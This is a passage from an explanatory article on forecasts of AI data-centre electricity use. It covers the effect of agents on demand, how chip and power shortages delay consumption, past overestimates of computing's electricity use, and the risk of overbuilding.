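Energy per task could rise or fall. Chips become about 40% more efficient each year, which alone would cut the energy for a 150 Wh task to about 39 Wh after four years. The IEA says that energy per AI task, including software improvements, has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Four more years at a tenfold rate would cut it 10,000-fold, but most of the evidence for the recent fall comes from short chats. Agents are taking on longer jobs, which use more tokens. If the number of heavy users doubled every year for four years, energy per task would have to fall 16-fold to keep electricity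 use flat. Better chips would cut it by a factor of 3.8, and software or smaller models would have to cut it by a further factor of 4.2.

*Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) examined the same question for the whole United States with an energy-system model. In its baseline, AI data centres use about 420 TWh in 2030 and 830 TWh in 2050. Faster efficiency gains cut demand to levels the researchers considered implausible, so they kept that case only as a stress test. The 2030 baseline figure looks high beside the IEA's 465 TWh for AI data centres worldwide, since both can be right only if the United States accounts for about nine-tenths of that use.

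### What the official forecasts assume about agents

None of the official forecasts has a separate input for agents. LBNL finished its study in 2024, before coding agents were widely used. The IEA's 2026 report discusses agents at length and estimates that one task on a medium-sized reasoning model takes about 50 Wh of GPU electricity, assuming four to six calls to the model. Hausfather's prompts each led to about 12 calls. But the IEA bases its forecast on projected server shipments, so the 50 Wh estimate does not enter the total.

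Agents influence the IEA's scenarios indirectly. The agency now expects its two low scenarios to diverge from the central one later than it projected in 2025, partly because people are adopting energy-intensive uses such as agents. It also sees a chance of higher demand after 2030 for the same reason.

It would be a mistake to add agents' electricity to the official totals. The chips that the IEA counts will run agents, chat and training alike, so adding 55 TWh for 50 million heavy users would count the same machines twice. The use-based method is better as a test of whether the forecast chips would have enough work. By TRT Haber's account, the IEA expects AI data centres to use an extra 350 TWh a year by 2030. At 3 kWh a day:

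350 TWh ÷ 365 ÷ 3 kWh ≈ 320 million people

If better chips cut the energy per task 3.8-fold, it would take about 1.2 billion heavy agent users to consume the 350 TWh. Far fewer would be enough to use the remaining capacity, because training, research, video and other uses will take a large part of that electricity. There could be a few hundred million heavy users by 2030, but that is far more than today.

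### Why a shortage delays the extra electricity

Data centres can't use electricity to run chips they don't have, so while logic or memory chips are in short supply, a surge in agent use mostly raises the price of computing and forces providers to ration it. The surge can also displace other uses, as when OpenAI closed its video generator. Electricity use rises later, after suppliers respond to the higher prices by producing more chips.

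Take an invented example, in gigawatts of AI capacity:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before agents spread | 60 | 100 |
| What customers want at the old prices, with agents | 75 | 130 |
| What suppliers can deliver | 60 | 120 |

Agents raise demand for computing capacity in 2027 by a quarter, or 15 GW, but they add nothing to the capacity running that year. The unmet demand leads to higher rental prices and longer waits. By 2030, new fabs and power plants have opened, and agents add 20 GW to the original forecast.

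Events in 2026 fit this pattern. Revenue from agents rose sharply in the spring, and providers capped customers' use while rents for old chips increased. The IEA's forecast of data center electricity consumption in 2030 rose only about 5% between spring and November. In its latest outlook, the IEA says shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook for data center electricity consumption". It had already moved its highest scenario closer to the central one for the years before 2030, leaving more room for growth afterwards.

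Electricity use can still rise a little without new chips. If agents work through the night, 45 GW of AI capacity might run at an average load of 70% instead of 60%:

45 GW × 8,760 hours × 10% ≈ 39 TWh a year

That is about half of what Gartner expects AI servers to add in 2027. The real effect would be smaller at companies that already fill quiet hours with training. High rents also encourage owners to keep running old chips, which use more electricity for the same work.

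If power becomes the tightest limit instead, agent demand will again raise prices first, this time for sites with a working power connection. It could then add gigawatts sooner than it could during a chip shortage, because developers can install gas turbines faster than chipmakers can build fabs, as long as manufacturers have turbines to sell.

Chip shipments are a better guide to electricity use in 2027 than any estimate of what agents need. Demand from agents matters more for the early 2030s, when the factories chipmakers are now planning will be running.

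### Past errors and the risk of overbuilding

Forecasters have overestimated computing's electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills claimed in *Forbes* that the internet used about 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy could use half the grid's electricity within a decade. Researchers at LBNL found the internet estimate about eight times too high. In 2007 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected that data centres would pass 100 TWh by 2011 if trends continued. Even in 2018 they used only 76 TWh, or 1.9% of the national total.

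Between 2010 and 2018, the work done by the world's data centres rose more than sixfold while their electricity use rose about 6%, mostly because of efficiency gains, according to a 2020 study in *Science* by Eric Masanet and colleagues. Companies moved their computing from underused server rooms to large cloud sites, which also used much less electricity for cooling. New AI sites can save little more on cooling. The IEA puts the overhead factor, a site's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, at 1.1–1.2 for the best large sites, compared with 1.5–1.7 for older ones.

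Recent estimates have been both too high and too low. A 2023 estimate of 3 Wh for a ChatGPT request was about ten times too high. *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), from the US think tank RAND, projected 21 GW of AI capacity for 2025, which now looks low beside Epoch AI's 30 GW. The IEA's projection for total data-centre use in 2025 was about right. Forecasts a year ahead are easier because most of the chips and buildings are already on order.

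Mills now directs the National Center for Energy Analytics, a think tank that favours more fossil-fuel production. Its report *The Rise of AI* forecasts that AI will need 75–100 GW of new American generating capacity to supply up to 1,000 TWh a year. Even 100 GW running all year would produce only 876 TWh, so existing plants would have to supply the rest. Mills's earlier error is a reason to check the assumption that growth will continue at its recent pace, though it doesn't make this forecast wrong.

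Sceptics argue that AI companies are building far more than customers will pay for. The IEA's spring forecast implies $3.9 trillion of investment in data centres between 2026 and 2030, more than the companies can fund from their own cash. Investors were growing wary in late 2025, and by early 2026 the neoclouds had lost almost all the market value they had gained since the previous March. Chinese officials, including the president, have warned of overinvestment, and developers in China have cancelled many projects. Some sceptics add that national forecasts extrapolate from a few places, such as Northern Virginia, where data centres are unusually concentrated.

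The best evidence against a glut is that customers are short of computing now. Buyers wait about six months for new accelerators, and six-year-old chips rent for more than they did in January. But this shortage is in 2026, and companies are ordering chips and power for 2029. A shortage also encourages them to order too much, as phone and PC makers did with memory in 2021. Still, it protects against a glut for a while, because companies can't build faster than suppliers can deliver.

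*The Rise of AI* also argues that the investment, though record-breaking, has not exceeded historic highs in comparable periods. This is only limited reassurance, because past building booms often ended in busts. The IEA expects investment in AI data centres to reach $32 trillion by 2050, more than was invested in railways, electrification and the internet combined.

Overbuilding could leave the capacity forecast correct but the electricity forecast too high. If the world builds the 240 GW that the IEA expects by 2030, but customers use less of it and average load falls from 48% to 35%, electricity use would be about 740 TWh instead of 1,000. Chip owners would bear most of the loss on their machines, which last about five years. Power stations and transmission lines last for decades, so a utility that had built them for the missing demand would have to recover the cost from its other customers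 unless the data centres had signed contracts to pay for it.
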